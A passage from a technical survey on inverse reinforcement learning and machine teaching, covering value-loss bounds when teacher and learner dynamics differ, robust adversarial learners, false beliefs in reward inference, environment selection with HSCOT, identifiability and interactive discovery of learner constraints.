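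The agent in the example can slip only once. Suppose instead that it starts in the good state and chooses at every step whether to stay or leave for the bad state, from which it cannot return. In the teacher's world, staying fails 10% of the time. The distance is still 0.2, but now the teacher earns only 0.53, while an agent that never slips could earn 10. A learner that matches the teacher leaves with 10% probability at every step and earns 9.47 less than it could.

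No other pair of worlds with these values can do worse. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the exact worst case for a single policy that runs under two sets of dynamics a distance $d$ apart. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}\right).$$

The gap between the optimal values of two worlds is no larger than the largest gap for any single policy, so this bound also limits the learner's loss. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$, the bound is 9.47. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual bound is too high because it adds the same error at every step, as if an agent that had already slipped could slip again.

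The two bounds converge as the mismatch shrinks. With a 1% slip they are 1.65 and 1.8. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is therefore right for small mismatches that recur at every step, but the bound becomes useless for larger ones. When $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the values of two policies can differ by at most 20, and the bound exceeds that once the slip is just over 11%.

The distance also compares actions by their labels, although the learner matches only states. Swapping the learner's two controls in the three-state example would raise the distance to 2 and the bound to 180. The learner would still lose 1.8, because it would use the other control.

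### When the learner cannot reach the demonstrated states

All this assumes that some policy in the learner's world produces the teacher's state visits. Let $\rho(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the teacher spends in state $s$. A matching policy $\pi$ must satisfy the flow equations that AWARE-CMDP uses for learners with hard constraints, with the teacher's shares filled in:

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)P_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}\rho(s')\,\pi(a\mid s')\,T^L(s\mid s',a) \quad\text{for every } s,$$

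and its probabilities must sum to 1 in each state. Since $\rho$ is known, these equations are linear in $\pi$. Viano and colleagues write them as a matrix equation and prove that it has a solution exactly when adding the known side of the equation as an extra column leaves the rank of the matrix unchanged.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative. Suppose that in the three-state example the teacher never slips and always reaches the good state, while the learner slips 10% of the time. The rank condition holds because the equations have a solution, but in that solution the learner takes the first action with probability 1.11 and the second with probability −0.11, so no real policy can match the teacher. The same paper also gives a simpler condition, that the matrix has full rank, but this can never hold because the flow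 equations always add up to a combination of the equations that make the probabilities sum to 1.

A correct test adds the missing inequalities, which turns the problem into a linear program like AWARE-CMDP's. Comparing rewards can also quickly rule out matching. A learner that matched the teacher would earn the same reward, so matching is impossible if the teacher earns more than any policy could earn in the learner's world. In the example, the teacher earns 9 and a learner that slips can earn at most 7.2.

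### What to show a learner whose dynamics really differ

If the teacher knows the learner's dynamics, it can solve for the best policy under them and demonstrate that policy in a simulator of the learner's world or with the learner's own body, as when someone guides a robot's arm by hand. The teacher and learner then have the same dynamics, so the guarantee for an ideal learner applies again.

The best policy under the learner's dynamics may look poor under the teacher's. Suppose taking a bridge instead of the road saves an hour, which is worth 1 unit of reward, and falling off the bridge loses 100 units. The bridge is the best route for a teacher that never falls, but a learner that falls on 2% of crossings would lose 2 units on average to gain 1. The learner should therefore take the road, and the teacher should demonstrate that route.

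A teacher that can only act in its own world can still choose which trajectories to show the learner. In the three-state example, it can discard the runs in which it slipped. The learner then sees only runs that reach the good state, and because it doesn't slip, it can match them and earn 9. Discarding accidents is dangerous when the learner faces the same hazard, since a learner that never sees anyone fall off the bridge learns nothing about how bad a fall is.

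The teacher must also decide whether to show actions or only states. Viano and colleagues argue for showing only states, because the actions that achieve a goal depend on the dynamics. They also point out that a learner with different dynamics generally cannot match both the teacher's states and its actions. Matching the actions in every state would require the teacher's policy, which leads to different states under different dynamics.

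The paper's example shows that states are not always the better choice. A learner that copied the teacher's action would always take the first action and earn the full 9, while one that matched states would earn 7.2. If the learner's controls were swapped, copying the action would earn −9, but matching states would still earn 7.2. Actions show what the teacher intended even when luck changed the outcome, but only if the learner's controls work the same way as the teacher's. A robot with different joints or a driver on ice should learn from states.

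### A learner that expects interference

When the teacher ignores the mismatch, the learner can guard against it. The robust learner of Viano and colleagues assumes that the demonstrations come from some world near its own, and it prepares for the worst such world. It models this as a game against an opponent, using only its own dynamics. At each step, the learner's action takes effect with probability $\alpha$, and with probability $1-\alpha$ the opponent chooses the action that is worst for the learner.

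The learner alternates between two calculations. For its current reward weights, it solves the game by repeatedly updating the value of each state:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp\Big(\min_{b}\,Q(s,a,b)\Big).$$

Here $Q(s,a,b)$ is the reward in $s$ plus the discounted value expected afterwards when the player picks $a$, the opponent picks $b$ and chance determines which action is executed. The player follows a softmax policy, and the opponent picks the action most damaging to the player. The learner then computes how often the two, sharing control, visit each state. It raises the weights of states they visit less often than the teacher did, lowers the other weights and solves the game again. Once the visits match the teacher's, it discards the opponent and keeps the player's policy.

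The opponent can account for the teacher's accidents in place of the player. In the three-state example with $\alpha = 0.9$, the opponent always picks the second action, so the pair can reach the good state 90% of the time only if the player always picks the first. Without the opponent, the player then earns 9, a loss of 0. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the opponent is weaker, so the player still has to account for some of the accidents itself, and its loss is 0.95. At $\alpha = 1$ there is no opponent, and the loss is again 1.8. Below 0.9 the pair cannot reach the good state as often as the teacher did, so no player can match the demonstration.

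The general theory gives less support for robustness. When the learner can match the teacher, the robust learner's bound is the ordinary bound plus $2(1-\alpha)|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the example, the bound rises from 18 to 38, although the actual loss falls to 0. Viano and colleagues find that the robust learner can have the better guarantee, but only when the learner cannot match the teacher exactly and the teacher's dynamics are closer to the opponent's worst case than to the learner's own. The evidence that robustness helps therefore comes mainly from the constructed example and from experiments.

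### Where caution costs reward

Viano and colleagues ran their main experiments in four grid worlds and in an object world, where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. At each step, noise sent the agent to a random cell with a probability of 0, 5% or 10% for the learner and between 0 and 20% for the teacher. In the grid worlds $\gamma$ was 0.99, so even a difference of 5 percentage points in noise gives a bound nearly five times the largest possible loss.

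The ordinary learner's reward fell roughly linearly as the teacher's world became noisier than its own. The robust learner's reward stayed close to that of an agent that knew the true reward. However, the main plots use whichever $\alpha$ performed best for the robust learner, and a real learner could not know this value in advance. In further tests, the robust learner also did better than the ordinary one with only three reward features. A version for continuous states and actions did better too, in a world that sometimes dragged the agent towards a dangerous centre.

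For a learner with 5% noise, $\alpha = 0.95$ gave enough protection until the teacher's noise exceeded 10%, and the stronger opponent at $\alpha = 0.9$ did so until it exceeded 15%. Beyond those points the reward declined as it did for the ordinary learner. Where both values gave enough protection, $\alpha = 0.9$ led to a lower reward. A player trained against an opponent tends to avoid places where one bad move would lose a lot of reward, and it takes a longer route that lowers its reward even when nobody interferes.

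Robustness also brought little benefit when the teacher's world was less noisy than the learner's. The ordinary learner generally performed well despite this mismatch, and the robust one sometimes did slightly worse. The distance $d$ is the same whichever world is noisier, so it cannot be used to distinguish this case from the reverse.

Viano and colleagues recommend setting the opponent strength $1-\alpha$ to about half the estimated distance between the dynamics. When exact matching is impossible, the value that minimises their bound is at most a quarter of the distance. Both rules require an estimate of the teacher's dynamics. A cooperative teacher could supply one, for example by saying that it slips about one time in ten. This may be easier for the teacher than working out the best policy for the learner's world.

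### When the learner is wrong about a shared world

The same bound covers a learner that acts in the teacher's world but holds false beliefs about its dynamics. If the learner's policy would match the teacher's state visits under the believed dynamics, the learner expects to earn exactly what the teacher earned. It falls short of that by the difference between what its policy earns under the believed dynamics and under the real ones, which is the difference Lobel and Parr bound.

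The table shows how a state-matching learner performs in the three-state example for four mismatches, each with a distance of 0.2. In the second and fourth rows, the learner cannot match the teacher, so it gets as close as it can.

| Teacher slips | Learner slips | Learner believes it slips | Learner earns | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 7.2 | 9 |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
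| 10% | 10% | 0% | 5.58 | 7.2 |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 9 | 9 |

In the third row, the learner assumes that slips never happen, so it mistakes the teacher's slips for choices and deliberately picks the second action 10% of the time. Because it also slips, it reaches the good state in only 81% of episodes. In this example, a learner is harmed only if it expects to slip less often than the teacher does.

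Overestimating danger can also do harm if the learner infers a reward from the demonstrations. Suppose the bridge is safe, but the learner believes that anyone who crosses it has a 20% chance of falling. It sees the teacher cross to save an hour. Someone would knowingly take that risk only if they considered a fall no worse than losing 5 hours, so the learner concludes that this is how bad a fall is at most, when it is really as bad as losing 100 hours.

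Nobody would notice the error on this bridge, because the learner crosses, as it should. If the teacher had told it the true penalty for a fall, it would have expected to lose 20 and taken the road, so the correct reward would have made it behave worse. But at another bridge, where the learner correctly estimates the risk at 2%, it will expect to lose at most 0.1 by crossing, so it will cross to gain 1 even though it actually loses 2 on average.

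The order of teaching therefore matters. If the learner settles on a reward and someone then convinces it that the first bridge is safe, its two errors no longer cancel, and it keeps the wrong reward unless it goes back to the demonstrations. A teacher that corrects the belief first avoids this problem. Demonstrations can also correct the belief if the learner uses them to update its world model as well as its reward. Under the learner's belief, thirty crossings without a fall would have a probability of about 0.1%. A learner that treats its world model as fixed would ignore this evidence.

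### Diagnosing false beliefs

To correct a learner's belief, the teacher has to know what the learner believes. Watching the learner pursue its own goals reveals little about this, because a learner that avoids a bridge may overestimate the chance of falling or may particularly dislike falling. Its choice depends only on the product of the probability it assigns to falling and how much it dislikes falling.

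The teacher can separate them by setting the goals itself. The learner crosses when told that the penalty for a fall is 4, but takes the road when the teacher raises the penalty to 6. If the learner maximises expected reward, it must therefore estimate the risk of falling at between one in six and one in four.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method on this principle. They assume that a person follows a softmax policy that would be nearly optimal if their beliefs about the dynamics were true. Given demonstrations on several tasks with known rewards, the algorithm searches for a single set of dynamics that makes the observed actions most likely across all the tasks. It needs several tasks because, if a person always heads for the same target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain their behavior. Reddy and colleagues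 also tried restricting the believed outcomes to ones that some action could really produce, which helped when the beliefs were close to the truth.

In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward of a demonstrator with false beliefs. It learned accurate rewards when given the dynamics the algorithm had recovered from the known tasks. Estimating the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than recovering the dynamics first.

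Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the tasks. People often crashed, and the recovered dynamics had a slower game speed than the real game, as if the players expected weaker forces. To assist the players, a program used these dynamics to predict where they expected each input to take them, then chose the action that would really lead there. Players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

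Here the machine inferred the person's false beliefs from their actions and worked around those beliefs without correcting them. A teacher could use the same method to find where the learner's believed dynamics differ most from the real ones, demonstrate those transitions, and test the learner on a new task before teaching the reward. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Anna Rafferty and colleagues that is closer to teaching. Rafferty's programs infer a student's misconceptions from the student's actions in settings such as educational games, and use them to generate personal hints and feedback. These programs choose from a fixed list of misconceptions, whereas Reddy's newer method can estimate continuous quantities such as the game speed.

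The method has limits that matter more to a teacher than to an assistant. It assumes the learner's beliefs stay the same, but a teacher is trying to change them, so each correction may require a new diagnosis. In continuous tasks, the researchers estimated at most seven parameters. They also note that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. Such a person would look mistaken, but teaching them the true dynamics would not help.

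*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) presents a method that jointly infers a person's preferences and their beliefs about a robot from their ratings of its behaviour, without knowing their goals in advance. In a user study where the robot's appearance misled people about it, the method recovered their true preferences, while earlier approaches could get them completely wrong.

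### Wrong dynamics in reward inference

Most of this research concerns machines that learn from people, and the demonstrator is the one with false beliefs. As in the bridge example, the inferred reward is wrong because the learner interprets behaviour using dynamics that the demonstrator did not plan with. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists who infer preferences from choices also rely on what people believe their actions will do. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports that standard methods can mistake a person's misconception about the environment for a preference.

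The harm from a mismatch between the teacher's and learner's world models depends on how much it changes behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and a learner that didn't know this. The error in the inferred reward closely followed the difference between the demonstrator's actual policy and the policy the learner's model predicted for the true reward. It followed the size of the error in the dynamics less closely. A teacher whose learner has false beliefs can therefore compare the demonstration with what the learner would expect someone with the true reward to do. If the two are close, the false beliefs probably do little harm to the inferred reward.

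The simulations gave similar results for demonstrators who discounted the future too heavily. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses a prize worth 1 that is one step away over a prize worth 4 that is four steps away. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will attribute this choice to the demonstrator's preferences instead of their impatience, and infer that the distant prize is worth at most 1.37 times as much as the near one.

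More data does not remove such errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies learners that infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learner cannot see the true state, so it estimates the state from observations using an imperfect model of the dynamics. The paper's bound on the reward error has three terms. One shrinks as people make more comparisons, one depends on the errors in the learner's model, and one comes from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable. Only a better model reduces the model-error term, much as only new features reduce the teaching risk.

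The learner updates its estimate of the state at every step, and each update brings in new model error. To keep the errors from building up, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

$\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both range from 0 to 1. If observations distinguish the states almost perfectly, $\kappa_\Phi$ is near 0, and the condition requires the next-state distributions to overlap by about three quarters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in the three-state example and in every grid where moves always succeed, because the same action can lead from two different states to entirely different places.

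## Choosing environments so that the reward carries over to other dynamics

A learner that shares its teacher's features and knows the true dynamics can still learn a reward that fails when the dynamics change. Demonstrations in one environment rule out only the rewards that would lead to different behaviour there. Some of the remaining rewards may lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. A teacher with several environments to choose from can look for ones where the remaining rewards would lead to different behaviours.

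### A longer way round

In the six-cell grid, the penalty for a grey cell is four times the penalty for a white one, but the teacher's full policy shows only that it is at least 2.54 times as large. A learner that infers a ratio of ten still behaves perfectly there. More demonstrations in that grid won't correct the ratio, because the learner already agrees with the teacher in every cell.

Suppose a second grid keeps the top row but replaces the bottom row with a longer corridor, so that the way round from the top right cell passes nine white cells instead of five. The way round now earns −1.23 and the shortcut still earns −1.08, so the teacher takes the shortcut. The learner goes round and loses 0.14. If the way round passed 31 cells, the learner would still take it and lose 0.84.

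The longer grid is also a better place to teach. From the top right cell the teacher takes the shortcut, but from the next cell along the corridor it goes the long way round. These two choices show that the penalty for a grey cell is between 3.79 and 4.80 times the penalty for a white one. Every reward in that range also produces the right policy in the original grid, so a reward learned in the longer grid carries over to the shorter one, but not vice versa.

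Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show the same asymmetry in a pair of small grids. They also sampled 200 random layouts of two by three cells. Some layouts narrowed the set of possible rewards to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger set.

### Four kinds of feedback as constraints

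Larian and colleagues let the teacher use other feedback besides demonstrations. It can compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory of the learner's, or stop the learner partway through one. They treat an emergency stop as a preference for staying in the current state over continuing. If the teacher never makes mistakes, each kind of feedback reduces to inequalities of the form

$$\langle \mathbf{w},\, \Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\rangle \geq 0,$$

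where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory, $\xi^+$ is the trajectory the teacher prefers and $\xi^-$ is the alternative. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the *feasible region*. Its volume, for weights of length at most 1, measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

The original six-cell grid shows how much the four kinds can differ:

| Feedback | Example | Cost of grey relative to white |
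|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher takes the detour from the top right cell | At least 2.54 |
| Correction | The teacher replaces the learner's shortcut with the detour | At least 2.54 |
| Comparison | The teacher prefers the shortcut to a detour with three bumps into the wall | At most 4.32 |
| Emergency stop | The teacher halts a learner that is about to move onto the grey cell and stay there | At least 1 |

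The demonstration also shows that white cells have a cost, because the teacher heads for the exit at every step. The correction gives only the one inequality. The comparison sets an upper limit that no demonstration in this grid could provide, since an optimal teacher never bumps into walls. If the teacher also says that it prefers a detour with two bumps to the shortcut, the learner knows that the cost ratio is between 3.79 and 4.32, a narrower range than all the demonstrations in the longer grid give.

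Larian and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller feasible region than demonstrations, corrections or stops do. Each of these is equivalent to some set of comparisons, so comparisons can impose all the same constraints. The region is strictly smaller if at least one comparison adds a constraint that the other kind of feedback does not imply.

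The order of the feedback types changes when there are few queries. In a grid with two features, the researchers drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each type and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every number of queries, because each one rules out the alternatives at every state it visits. Comparisons came close only at 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and emergency stops, the region levelled off at a much larger size.

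This result favours demonstrations in two ways. It counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although comparing two trajectories takes much less effort than performing the task. The comparisons were also random, and a teacher that picks the pairs can do far better, as the two questions about bumps show.

### When no feedback in one environment is enough

Comparisons cannot remove every ambiguity. Suppose some environments contain icy cells, which have their own feature and weight, but the training grid has none. Every trajectory in the training grid then has an ice total of 0, so feedback there gives no information about the weight of ice.

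Theorem 1 of Larian and colleagues generalises this case. Let $\mathcal{V}_1$ be the space spanned by the differences $\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)$ between trajectories in the first environment. If the second environment has a difference outside this space, some direction $u$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{V}_1$ but not to that difference. Adding a multiple of $u$ to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses at least one comparison in the second.

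The reversed comparison may involve two poor trajectories, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will behave worse in the second environment. The theorem also doesn't cover the two grids above. In the six-cell grid, the differences between trajectories already span both features, and the ambiguity comes from relying on demonstrations alone. A teacher should therefore first check whether another kind of feedback would resolve the ambiguity, since that may take less work than building a new environment.

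### HSCOT

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first picks environments, then feedback. The teacher knows the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment, but not the environments where the learner will later act.

1. For each training environment, the teacher lists every constraint that the available feedback could produce there. Together these lists form the set $\mathcal{U}$.
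2. It picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, and repeats this until the chosen environments cover all of $\mathcal{U}$.
3. Within the chosen environments, it picks the piece of feedback that adds the most uncovered constraints, and again repeats until it has covered $\mathcal{U}$.
4. The learner infers a reward from the chosen feedback.

The aim is to use as few environments as possible, then as few pieces of feedback as possible. A greedy search is fast but may not find the smallest set.

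HSCOT counts constraints without measuring how much each one shrinks the feasible region. The definition of $\mathcal{U}$ merges identical constraints but keeps weaker ones that others imply. For example, once the learner knows from the longer grid that the penalty for grey is at least 3.79 times the penalty for white, the original grid's bound of 2.54 is redundant. HSCOT can still count that bound as uncovered, so the teacher may visit an environment that teaches the learner nothing.

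### Results on held-out environments

The HSCOT experiments used two domains, each with 50 environments that shared a reward but had different layouts. One was a 6-by-6 grid world. The other, LavaMiniGrid, had four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step. Each of 10 runs excluded 10 of the 50 environments from the teaching and measured the learner's average regret in those 10.

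The baseline drew feedback at random from all the training environments. It used as many queries as HSCOT, though the paper does not give the number. Both sets of feedback went to a maximum-margin learner of the kind Abbeel and Ng introduced.

In the grid world, HSCOT left no regret on the held-out environments with any kind of feedback, and in LavaMiniGrid it left almost none. Random feedback left more regret in every case and covered only a small fraction of $\mathcal{U}$. HSCOT covered all of $\mathcal{U}$, as expected, because it does not stop until it has.

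Larian and colleagues conclude that the choice of environments is critical, but their baseline also chooses feedback differently from HSCOT. The two methods often used a similar number of environments. With corrections in LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT used 6.9 on average and the baseline 7.0. The largest gap was for emergency stops in the same domain, where HSCOT used 12.0 and the baseline 15.0. A teacher that picked environments at random and then chose feedback carefully would show how much each stage contributes, but the experiments did not include one.

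The best kind of feedback also depends on the task. With random queries, emergency stops beat comparisons in LavaMiniGrid, because stops tend to happen just before the learner enters lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch. But even when HSCOT chose the stops, its average regret was 0.188 in a set of maps that covers all 50 LavaMiniGrid environments, compared with 0 for each of the other kinds of feedback.

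HSCOT assumes that the learner has the same features as the teacher and that the reward is linear in them. If the learner cannot tell grey from white, it receives different constraints from the ones the teacher counts, and choosing other grids will not fix that. The method also assumes error-free feedback, and we can expect it to work on new environments only if they resemble the training ones.

### How many environments are enough

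HSCOT used between 4 and 12 environments on average. Theoretical results show that far fewer can suffice under favourable conditions, and that in some settings no number is enough.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that designs its own tasks. In each task, a person optimises a fixed, unknown reward plus a known reward that the learner adds. The learner builds an environment in which every state offers two actions, staying there forever or moving to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the unknown and added rewards must sum to at least 0. The learner then adjusts the added reward and gets another demonstration. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability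 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a slightly more complex version that changes only the environment.

If someone else picks the tasks, the learner may see the same task forever and never identify the reward, but it can handle that task by copying the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count how often the learner makes a significant mistake. After each one, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. For $d$ reward parameters and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, their algorithm makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

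Two environments can be enough if the teacher earns a bonus for acting randomly, because the probabilities of the worse actions then reveal how much worse they are. As *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows, the teacher's policy $\pi_i$ in environment $i$ determines the reward once the value $v_i(s)$ of each state is known:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_i(a\mid s) + v_i(s) - \gamma_i\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s').$$

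Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. This gives $|S|\cdot|A|$ linear equations for $2|S|$ unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. Two teachers with different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

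Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a teacher can run before teaching, which is whether the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In a 100-cell grid where moves randomly go astray, randomness levels of 0.2 and 0.4 together passed the test.

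The test can give the wrong answer when the dynamics are estimated, since tiny errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the second smallest singular value must exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about $2.5\epsilon$. The learner also needs accurate estimates of the teacher's action probabilities, which may take many demonstrations for rare actions.

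A learner cannot identify the reward from any number of environments if part of the state, such as the wind, changes independently of everything the agent does. Adding 1 to the reward whenever the wind blows from the north doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent cannot affect the wind. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the wind remains outside the agent's control.

Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for a weaker goal: that every reward consistent with the teachers' behaviour in the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. This goal is met exactly when watching a teacher in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid, observing four teachers under different wind patterns was enough to act optimally under new patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

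Knowing the right features can remove even this ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799. When the researchers restricted the reward to a combination of three known features, the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

### Letting the learner choose

A teacher that cannot compute the constraints in advance could let the learner pick the environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for doing this with a fixed list of possible dynamics, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator. The learner picks dynamics from the list, and an expert demonstrates the task under them.

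For each option, the learner estimates how strongly the expert's best policy would respond to changes in the reward, in every direction of reward space. An option is informative if the policy responds strongly to changes in directions the learner still knows little about. This estimate depends on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through all the options to roughly estimate the reward. It then always picks the most informative option.

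For $n$ rounds of $m$ trajectories each, Villin and colleagues bound the learner's loss under any dynamics $P$ by

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\Big(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}\Big) + \mathcal{O}\big(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\big).$$

$d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the available dynamics can reveal, $d_\star$ is a similar number that accounts for noise, and $B_\theta$ limits the length of the reward weights. $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best policy under $P$ depends on directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations shrink the first term, at a rate that does not depend on the number of options. Feedback from a grid without ice cannot teach the reward weight of ice, and likewise only a better list of options can reduce the second term.

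The researchers tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the first column, all the training dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree. In the second, some were nearly redundant and others were unusual.

| How the learner picked dynamics | Evenly diverse options | Unevenly diverse options |
|---|---|---|
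| Most informative, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Using several dynamics accounts for most of the improvement in the first column. Careful selection matters more when some of the options are redundant, because cycling through them then wastes demonstrations. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, the learner without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that a learner cycling through the mazes reached with 100.

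The guarantee requires the warm-up, but the learner did better without it in these experiments. A teacher that knows the true reward would not need a warm-up, because it could compute from the start how informative each option is. No experiment has compared such a teacher with HSCOT.

The learner often picked mazes with no solution. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the other cells are worth the same. A teacher that only considered solvable mazes would miss these demonstrations.

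### Testing a learned reward

The most direct check is held-out regret, which measures how much true reward the learner loses when it acts in environments that played no part in the teaching. The result depends on which environments the tester picks. Larian and colleagues drew test environments from the same generator as the training environments and reported the average regret, which can hide a serious failure in one environment. Villin and colleagues reported the worst case.

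In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a shorter check, which they compare to a driver's test. They call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned in an environment if it loses at most $\epsilon$ of true reward from every starting state. The tester asks the learner a few questions, such as which of two trajectories it prefers, and infers from the answers whether it is aligned.

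Brown and colleagues pass a learner only if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the true one. They require more than a fit to the teacher's behaviour because a reward of zero everywhere fits it too. In the six-cell grid, it is enough to ask whether the learner strictly prefers the detour to the shortcut and whether it strictly prefers leaving to wandering. An exact test can't rely on the learner's actions alone, because an indifferent learner may pick the right ones by luck.

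The learner that thinks the penalty for grey is ten times that for white passes this test because the test covers only the six-cell grid. It fails if the tester asks about the nine-cell detour. A good test, like a good lesson, therefore needs environments in which the remaining rewards lead to different choices. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

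Their proofs assume that the learner is rational and has the tester's features. A learner that lacks some features or has its own preference constraints may answer every question correctly and still act differently in a new environment. Measuring held-out regret would reveal this in the environments the tester tries, because it uses the learner's behavior without assuming what causes it.

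## Finding the learner's constraints from its responses

AWARE-CMDP and AWARE-BIL require the teacher to know the learner's constraints in advance, but a teacher often doesn't. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that without feedback, a teacher that doesn't know the constraints can generally do no better than ignore them and demonstrate the optimal policy.

In the example with stars and pluses, the learner accepts at most 10% of its time on stars ($x \leq 0.1$) and earns 0.1 from the optimal demonstration and 0.91 from (0.1, 0.9). A learner that accepts at most 10% on pluses ($y \leq 0.1$) would earn 1 from the optimal demonstration and 0.19 from (0.1, 0.9). A teacher that cannot tell which of these learners it has therefore has no demonstration that is best for both, and any departure from the optimal policy loses reward if the learner has no constraints.

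A teacher that can narrow down the possible constraints can still improve its worst case without feedback. If it knows that it faces one of these two learners, it can show (0.48, 0.52), from which either learner earns 0.57, whereas the optimal demonstration guarantees only 0.1. The claim therefore holds best for a teacher that doesn't know which constraints are likely.

The teacher can use feedback to find out the learner's constraints. Tschiatschek and colleagues let the teacher and learner interact in rounds. In each round, the teacher demonstrates a policy, starting with the optimal one. The learner, which has hard constraints, responds with the nearest policy in its feasible set $\Omega^L$. The teacher observes the feature expectations of that policy and chooses its next demonstration.

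### ADAWARE-VOL

The teacher called ADAWARE-VOL keeps an estimate of everything the learner might be able to do. At first the estimate contains the feature expectations of every policy in the environment. When the teacher shows $\mu^T$ and the learner responds with $\mu^L$, the teacher keeps only the points $\mu$ that satisfy

$$\langle \mu^T-\mu^L,\; \mu-\mu^L\rangle \leq 0.$$

This inequality describes a half-space. Its boundary passes through the learner's response, at right angles to the line from there to the demonstration.

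The cut never removes a point the learner can reach. Suppose the learner could reach a removed point. Its feasible set is convex, so it could also reach every point on the segment from $\mu^L$ to that point. A short step along this segment would bring it closer to the demonstration, which is impossible because $\mu^L$ is already the nearest point it can reach.

The teacher next demonstrates the best policy allowed by its current estimate of the learner's constraints. It finds this policy by solving the same linear program as AWARE-CMDP, with the learner's limits replaced by one inequality for each response so far. It stops when the learner's feature expectations come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrated ones.

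In the two-object example, the learner with $x \leq 0.1$ responds to (1, 0) with (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.9, 0), so the inequality becomes $0.9(x - 0.1) \leq 0$, which is equivalent to the learner's constraint. The teacher's second demonstration is (0.1, 0.9). The learner matches it and earns 0.91, the most it can. The teacher still doesn't know why the learner avoids stars, but it doesn't need to, because only the limit on $x$ affects the reward.

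A learner with more constraints may need more rounds. If this learner also never spent more than half its time on pluses, it would respond to (0.1, 0.9) with (0.1, 0.5). The teacher would learn that $y \leq 0.5$ and find the best demonstration on its third attempt.

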